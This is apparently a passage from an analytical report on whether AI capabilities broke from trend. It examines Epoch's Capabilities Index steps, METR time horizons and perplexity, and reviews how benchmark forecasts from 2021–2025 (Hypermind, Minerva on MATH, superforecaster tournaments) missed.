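| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, across harnesses | 7.8% to 99.9% | 92 | 9.4 | One | Mixes a new model with a new harness | None |

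## Did capability as a whole break from trend, or only single tests?

Claude Opus 5 jumped on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 but did not set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the broadest measure of capability. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, Opus 5 has an ECI of 161.6, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 six weeks before Opus 5. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the ECI record by almost 13 points in two steps, in September and December 2024. Capability as a whole probably did break from trend then, and no case since is as clear. It is less certain how far that break extended beyond mathematics and programming.

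### Eight curves and four measures

An analyst who tries enough curves can find a bend in almost any completed data series. To address this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ranks curves by how well they predict scores they weren't fitted to.

The study covers four measures. The first is the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second is the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The researchers built the other two. One is a mathematics index that combines question-by-question results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME exams and the MathArena collection. The other is an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that require a model to write working code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, with *y* as the score and *t* as the time in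 years.

| Curve | Equation | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant rate in each group, with a possible jump and change of slope between them |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a breakpoint | Constant rate, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slow acceleration |
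| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | An infinite score at date *t*₀ |

The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the scores that followed. They then added one observation, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until the data ran out. They judged the curve with the lowest average error to be the best. They calculated errors at several forecasting distances, up to a year, but had decided beforehand that six months would be the main one. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast and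 short enough for the data available.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. These conclusions held when the researchers used all the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of record-setting models, and when they used daily values instead of releases so that a busy month of launches would not count for more.

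The study is much less informative about the shape of the acceleration. Several other curves that rise faster than a line also did well on each measure, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve may hardly matter for a forecast six months ahead, but it matters a great deal over several years, because the reasoning split predicts steady progress while the hyperbola predicts an infinite score on a particular date.

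The choice of candidate curves also involved some hindsight. Cross-validation keeps later scores out of each fit, but Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split and no reasoning models to fit it to. So although the result is good evidence that two lines describe what happened, it is weak evidence that anyone could have used them to predict the jump.

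#### When did the acceleration start?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. (Growing 40% faster would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.) April is five months before the first reasoning model. The early date may be a side effect of the method, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before a jump to pass near the points on both sides.

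Estimates of the change in slope also depend on where the analyst places the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index, calculated for Claude Mythos Preview, showed a slope between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one across different breakpoints. An evaluator who needs a rate for a capability prior therefore has reason to be somewhat suspicious of any single figure for the speed-up.

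### How general was it?

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. One explanation in Epoch AI's study is that the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, an unusually restricted setting that developers have not concentrated on in recent reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study had little statistical power to detect a break there and could have missed a real acceleration.

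Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Many of the same models also appear in all three measures, and the ECI itself draws on mathematics and programming tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

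The break was much wider than one exam, because it appears in software tasks as well as competition mathematics. But nobody has shown an equally sharp break in, say, the quality of legal advice or the management of a long project, so "capability as a whole" has a limited meaning here. Hong found that the leading models still fell short of an employee on real work. That is a reason to expect that some abilities lagged, although we can't infer their earlier trend from it.

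### The steps between records

A simpler check is to list every model that set a new overall ECI record and see how far it moved the record. Epoch AI's September table gives 17 such steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, or 16 if the list stops at GPT-5.5 Pro. The last two columns below adjust for the time between records, using the rates of Epoch's two lines, which are 6 points a year up to September 2024 and 14 a year afterwards.

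| New record | Date | Days since last record | Step | Expected gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 352 | 0.32 | 5.8 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 40 | 1.10 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34 | 1.19 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 38 | 1.20 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 84 | 6.64 | 1.4 | +5.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 96 | 6.03 | 3.7 | +2.3 |
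| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 104 | 1.96 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 16 | 2.43 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 55 | 0.45 | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 58 | 2.49 | 2.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 61 | 0.29 | 2.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 42 | 2.77 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 23 | 2.01 | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 56 | 1.15 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
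| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 28 | 2.33 | 1.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 | 3.16 | 1.9 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 47 | 0.77 | 1.8 | −1.0 |

The median step is 2.0 points. Two steps are much larger than the rest, o1-mini's at 6.6 points and o1's at 6.0, and the next largest is 3.2. Together, these two account for about a third of the total gain since GPT-4. (o1-preview came out on the same day as o1-mini and scored 0.9 points lower, so either could be the true record-holder.)

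The two large steps also change the shape of the distribution. The standard deviation is 1.8 points for all 17 steps and 0.9 without those two. An analyst who fitted a normal distribution to the other 15 would find o1 nearly 5 standard deviations above the mean, which should happen about once in a million steps, and o1-mini even further out. So either the steps have a heavy upper tail, or something changed in late 2024 and those two steps come from a different distribution than the rest.

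The smallest steps are uncertain. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but the 90% range for GPT-5 Pro's score is 148.9 to 152.5. Refitting the index could easily remove that record or add another, which would also change the number of steps and the median. The two large steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, are more certain. The previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a fixed score of 130, and the 90% ranges are 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1.

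#### Allowing for elapsed time

A record set three months after the previous one should beat it by more than a record set after three weeks. Dividing each gain by the time since the previous record adjusts for this, but gives implausible rates when the gap is short. o3, which arrived 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be the fastest advance of all, at 55 points a year, while o1-mini would rank fourth and o1 seventh.

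Subtracting the expected gain works better. o1-mini is still 5.3 points above expectation, but o1 is only 2.3 points above if the forecaster knows the new rate of 14 points a year. That miss is similar in size to those of several later records, which fell about 2 points below expectation. This suggests one large surprise in September 2024, followed by faster and fairly regular progress. However, a forecaster in December 2024 did not know the new rate, and at the old rate o1 was 4.5 points above expectation.

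The adjustment also shows a large surprise in the opposite direction, a shortfall of 5.5 points. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI puts the next longest lead, o1's, at a little over three months. The shortfall probably occurred because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it appeared. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 scores 113.0, about 13 points below GPT-4. A count that begins at GPT-4 leaves out the step up to GPT-4, which may have been twice as large as either of the steps in late 2024.

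Release schedules also affect step sizes. Eleven models set new records in the 18 months after o1, typically about seven weeks apart. If developers had released half as many models, the steps would have been larger even if underlying progress had been the same. A tail estimated from these steps should therefore apply to a stated period, such as the next three months, rather than to "the next model".

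#### Did the first reasoning models fall outside the old trend's range?

o1-mini was inside the 90% interval that Epoch AI now draws around the trend line for non-reasoning models. For 12 September 2024, the line is at 132.6, with an interval of about 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. Its standardised surprise is 1.3, which would not count as a break. o1 scored 142.7, clearly above its upper limit of about 139, with a standardised surprise of 2.7.

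But half of the ten records used to fit that line came out after o1-mini, and they made it steeper. A forecaster in early September 2024 would have had only five records, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A straight line through today's scores for those five rises by just 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of 129.2 for o1-mini, with a spread of 1.5 points including the uncertainty of the line. o1-mini would have been 4.8 times that spread above the forecast. With so few points, the correct distribution is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a 0.8% probability of a result at least that high.

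If the forecaster had added o1-mini to the data and refitted, the prediction for o1 would have been 133.2 with a spread of 4.0. The surprise would have fallen to 2.4, and the probability of a result at least as high would have risen to about 4%. The first break widened the next forecast so much that the second was only just outside the 90% interval. These figures are somewhat artificial, because the index did not exist in 2024 and the calculation ignores measurement error in the scores. Still, they show how much the conclusion depends on the date of the forecast. September 2024 was a clear break given the records available at the time, but it looks much milder with hindsight about what ordinary language models were still going to achieve, and December is then the stronger case.

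### Has 2026 followed the new trend?

The records set since Epoch AI's study can test the steady line for reasoning models. A line through the 11 records from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) rises 13.4 points a year. The table compares the line's predictions with the next three records with available scores.

| Model | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 159.4 | 161.7 | 2.3 |
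| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.1 | 162.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 164.3 | 166 | 1.7 |

All three landed above the line, by one to two months of progress. This could be the start of a slight acceleration, or it could equally be the effect of one high score in April that later records had to exceed. If progress were speeding up sharply, the gaps should have grown over the summer, but they did not. The index rose 16 points in 13 months, from GPT-5's 150 to the 166 that Lee reports for Astra. That is about 15 points a year, close to its average since the first reasoning models.

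Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 168 for a record set in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the newer models at the top of the index, would need to score above 174 to count as a break from trend at that date. This evidence is incomplete because Epoch's September table has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, the model for which Anthropic calculated its steeper slope. A trend based on tested public models can miss an advance that a developer has so far mostly kept private.

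#### Where the other measures stand

METR's time horizon can no longer show whether the most capable models have broken from trend. METR can estimate a horizon only if its tasks are long enough for the model to fail. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. That result fits both the old trend and a large break above it.

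The same problem affected a related measure in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the time horizon for answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. A calculation on a subset of short tasks gave 9.2 minutes for Astra, but the post's overall estimate was 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The full range covers almost three doublings. Astra probably improved a great deal on this measure, but an evaluator couldn't say by how much without new, longer tasks.

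Hacking ability may have improved faster than the general index. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported results on its cyber tasks that were above both of the trends it had fitted. The general index can therefore stay near its trend while one dangerous skill improves faster.

### Is perplexity a smoother measure?

Benchmarks eventually stop being useful, and each replacement can create an artificial jump. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might avoid this. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a series of log-perplexity scores for the company's base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further for particular uses. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower scores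 are better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. A score of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was 40%, and a score of 0.76 means it was 47%. The same test can be used for many years without scores reaching a ceiling, so a series like this could in principle provide a much longer trend than any benchmark.

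Perplexity hasn't improved smoothly in practice. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Scores started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. Perplexity therefore broke from trend in 2026, when the ECI stayed near its trend line, and barely changed in late 2024, when the ECI jumped. The two measures differed in late 2024 because writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower the perplexity of its base model, as OpenAI acknowledges.

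Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent to automated research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the series' shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but mentions two possible problems: the test set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which could hide real progress unless OpenAI corrected for the change.

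Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. Microsoft could report a comparable score for its MAI-2 Base model (0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model) only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer. Those data come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so perplexity on them has the same emphasis on programming that limits Epoch's results.

Even with a reliable perplexity trend, an evaluator would still have to translate perplexity into abilities. According to OpenAI, its models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems once log-perplexity reached about 0.76, and nobody could have known that level beforehand. The lower perplexity may not have caused the advance, since many other things were improving at the same time. Perplexity also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and near that floor a small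 drop in perplexity may correspond to a large gain in ability. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

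## Why did forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 fall so far short?

Analysts fitted most of the trends discussed so far after the results were in, so they never had to state their uncertainty in advance. In 2021 and 2022, however, several groups of forecasters gave probability distributions for benchmark scores a year or more ahead. Language models then did better than the forecasters expected, sometimes reaching scores they had considered almost impossible. The centres of the distributions were too low mainly because researchers found better ways to train and use language models, which earlier scores gave no sign of. The forecasters also gave too little probability to a surprise of that kind, and only this second error bears directly on how heavy the tails should be.

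### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants gave a full probability distribution for the frontier score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; Something Something v2, which tests how well models recognise actions in videos; and a version of CIFAR-10 that tests how well they classify images altered to fool them.

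Steinhardt (2022) said in the abstract of his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
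| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. The two vision results were some way from the centre of the forecasts, but the forecasters had given them a reasonable probability. If the four questions were independent and the intervals were well calibrated, two or more results would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time.

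The largest miss by far was on MATH. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023) reports that the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If that means a probability of 5%, and the distribution was roughly normal in log-odds, its standard deviation was about 0.33 and the actual score was about 5.9 standard deviations above the centre. The chance of a result at least that high under a normal distribution is about two in a billion. If the forecasters gave a score above 20% a probability lower than 5%, the surprise was even larger.

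The forecasters expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These forecasts were not unusually pessimistic for the time. Steinhardt found them startlingly high, and wrote in 2021 that the top of his own range for 2025 might not have included 50%. In log-odds, the forecasters expected scores to rise by 2.7 over four years, but they rose by 2.6 in the first year.

### How Minerva reached 50%

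The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google Research language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Standard text cleaning often strips out formulas, so they wrote a process that kept the formulas. To test the model, they showed it four worked examples, which led it to write out its reasoning. They then sampled 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer.

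| System | MATH score | Gain in log-odds over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Minerva, one solution per problem | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% | 0.69 |

The further training produced nearly two-thirds of the gain and the voting about a quarter. Model size mattered much less than one might expect, since a version of Minerva with only 8 billion parameters scored 25.4% with voting, which would have exceeded the 20% that the forecasters thought extremely unlikely.

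Almost all the earlier evidence was about model size. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters, and all scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They extended the slight upward trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, some 10²³ times as many as Minerva had. PaLM's 8.8% suggests they were roughly right about the effect of size alone. But their projection depended on training data and test methods staying the same. They also found that accuracy fell when models wrote out a solution before answering. Step-by-step solutions were central to Minerva's result a year later, so a forecaster who had read the paper closely would have had reason to discount one of the techniques that broke the trend.

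Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains would need new algorithms. In announcing the Minerva model, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) mention a similar belief that such progress would take major advances in architecture and training, external tools, or even a paradigm shift. Minerva instead combined better data with prompting and voting methods that other researchers had already published. None of these ingredients was mysterious, but forecasters would have had to guess that someone would combine them within ten months.

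Memorised answers do not seem to explain the jump. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that a mid-sized Minerva model had answered correctly with the largest majorities, searched for them in the mathematical web pages used for training, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. After reading a sample of solutions, they estimated that about 8% of the correct final answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Not counting those answers would lower the score by a few points.

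#### A record can lag behind the technology

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, though Ajeya Cotra dates the paper to the day before. If Google had waited another week, the best published score would presumably still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Forecasts of record scores have to allow for such accidents of timing, which can change the outcome a lot when one paper supplies a whole year's progress.

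The old record also understated what existing models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran the same test on davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%. Measured from that score, Minerva's advance was 31 points (1.5 in log-odds) rather than 43 points (2.6). Part of the apparent jump was therefore earlier progress for which no one had published a score. An evaluator should include that part when forecasting the published record, but leave it out of a prior about a model's true capability.

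### Did the contest cause the miss?

The contest had obvious weaknesses. Each benchmark had only $5,000 in prize money for all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average entrant could expect about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, which is a serious flaw if the purpose is to learn how much probability forecasters assign to extreme results.

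The limit probably mattered for MMLU but not for MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest and had complained about the limit, said afterwards that he had not reached it on MATH. He would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined two distributions, but he thought it 90% likely that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he thought there was about a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could have chosen any width.

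The forecasters also had few results to extrapolate from, because in 2021 only versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had published scores on MATH. That is a fair excuse for centring the forecasts on the wrong value, but it was also a reason to give them a wide spread, because a few low scores from two families of models are weak evidence of what other methods might achieve. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out a precedent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, almost the same as the jump on MATH. One precedent picked after the event can't establish a base rate, but forecasters in 2021 could have looked for others like it.

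A better-paid forecast without the interface limit was not much more accurate. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool that accepted any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave about a 25% chance of a higher score in 2026. They made no forecast for 2022, but they must have thought a score of 50% by then much less likely. The contest's flaws therefore can't explain most of the MATH miss.

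### The second round

Two and a half weeks after Minerva appeared, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares with the results. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, his 41st percentile, and GPT-4 took the MMLU record to 86.4%, his 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was similar to his and slightly better. Hypermind's entrants did well on MATH, where the result fell inside their distribution even though it was narrower than Steinhardt's. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution for the second year running.

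That second MMLU miss was easier to avoid than the Minerva miss. In July 2022 the Hypermind median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. He said so publicly a month before the question closed. From the July median, the miss was 14 points, or 0.88 in log-odds, twice the previous year's miss. One participant suspected that less informed entrants forecast too low because the platform displayed the current record.

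In addition to extrapolating, Steinhardt listed ways to improve on Minerva's MATH score and estimated what each might add, such as up to 25 points from a better method than majority voting and about 5 from more training data. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. When he reviewed the forecast, he found that his list had included most of the right causes, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well. Forecasters can use this approach to anticipate improvements they know about, even when past scores don't reflect them.

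Two results near the middle of a distribution are weak evidence of skill, as Steinhardt acknowledges. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results land in the central half of the distribution only a quarter of the time. The eligibility rules also affected the comparison. The paper with the 69.6% MATH result also included a method for choosing among answers that raised the score by about 10 points, to close to 80%, but that version was ineligible because it used training data the question did not allow.

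### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger sample, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Three of these were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

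The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

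The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks were defensible. Events with a probability of 20% to 45% are common, and all three errors could have come from central estimates that were somewhat too low. The superforecasters did worse, and the olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

The four outcomes are closely related, because a general improvement in language models raises all of them, so counting the four misses as four separate breaks from trend overstates the evidence for heavy tails. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters would have given the whole set a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts about one in 500. If a single cause drove all four, the chance of the whole set could be as high as that of its least likely member, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true figures are somewhere between these extremes.

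For the MATH score in 2024, the tournament's AI experts and Steinhardt gave nearly the same median, 80% and 80.7%, but the experts' 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. In log-odds, the distance from his median to his 95th percentile was about 40% longer than theirs. When he reviewed the forecasts in August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. For a sound 95th percentile, that chance would be 5%. The crowd's opinion is only a stand-in for the result, but it drew on another year of information, and by that standard the experts' median was good and their upper tail was too thin.

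In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored by the time many of them answered. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their failure to predict Minerva, and suggests that the experts may have done better because they heard about it in time.

Both groups also expected spending on AI to grow little. Ajeya Cotra reports that they put the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 at only $100 million to $180 million, while she expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. According to the discussion under her article, participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that existing trends could not last. The experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Forecasters who expect flat spending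 will also expect slower gains in capability, which may partly explain why so many forecasts erred in the same direction.

Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why their AI forecasts fell short. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a simple extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. The median of all the forecasts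 was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either. These results support centring a capability prior on the trend, but they do not show how wide the prior should be.

### A broader set of AI questions

The MATH and MMLU forecasts became well known partly because they missed by so much, so they may be a biased sample. The discussion under Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* includes a warning against updating too strongly on them, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much AI progress.

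A later analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), used a larger tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It covered 69 of the tournament's 111 questions, those with clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the result fell. If the forecasts were well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

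Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions combined, because errors in different categories roughly cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are good indicators of AI progress. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are the relevant ones for a capability prior, and the forecasts for those questions were centred too low.

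The tails were also too thin, at least on the lower side. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have been four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th. This is compatible with the finding of no bias, because the test Prieto used (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) is not sensitive to errors in the tails. With 69 questions, it detects a deviation only if the share of results below some percentile differs from the expected share by more than about 16 percentage points, so up to about 26% of the results could have fallen below the 10th percentile undetected.

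Prieto also checked whether any of the largest misses occurred because a paper happened to appear just before the deadline, as with Minerva. He thought none did.

### Errors of the centre and errors of the spread

It takes many forecasts to tell a bad centre from a spread that is too small, because either error can produce a single large standardised surprise. If the centre is always too low, most of the surprises will be positive, and the forecaster should raise the centre. If the spread is too small, the surprises will fall on both sides of zero with a standard deviation above 1, and the forecaster should widen the whole distribution. If most surprises are ordinary and a few are enormous, the forecaster should use heavier tails.

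The MATH forecast for 2022 is the strongest argument for heavier tails, because raising the centre or widening the spread enough to cover Minerva's score would have made the forecast implausible. With the spread of 0.33 estimated above, the centre would have had to be at least 37% for the score to fall within the 90% interval, which would have been hard to defend when the record was 6.9%. With the centre kept at 12.7%, the spread would have had to be 3.6 times as large, giving a 90% interval from 2% to 50%. That distribution would also have put 28% of its probability below 6.9%, although a record can't fall. A forecaster who wanted to allow for a score like Minerva's would have done better to keep most of the probability near 12.7% and put a small amount on much higher scores.

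The two Hypermind forecasts for MMLU missed mostly because their central estimates were too low. Both missed in the same direction, and entrants in the second round could have corrected much of the error by reading about existing models. Low central estimates probably also explain most of the superforecasters' error in the persuasion tournament. The experts' forecast for MATH in 2024 had a sensible central estimate but a thin tail.

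An evaluator should therefore remove any consistent bias from the record before estimating tail weight, because a long run of forecasts that were slightly too low can look like a heavy upper tail. However, the size of the bias was only clear in hindsight. The Hypermind entrants of 2021 did not know that their centre was too low, and some of them might have guessed that it was too high, as Steinhardt did. They should have widened the distribution to allow for a misplaced centre. How much of the correction belongs in the tail depends on whether the evaluator's method has a known bias that still applies to the next model.

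## Have forecasts made since late 2024 been better?

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have become much more accurate since 2022, at least among people who follow AI closely. In a large survey at the end of 2024, the median forecasts were too high for some of the five benchmarks and too low for others, but none missed by as much as the 2021 forecast for MATH. A panel of prominent experts did less well, and its forecasts were mostly too low. Long-range forecasts did worst. Most forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2030s or much later, but a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved it in November 2026.

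### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

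Five questions were each about the record score on a different benchmark. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld of simple tasks on a computer desktop. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath as it stood before Epoch added its hardest tier.

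| Benchmark | Record at first | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

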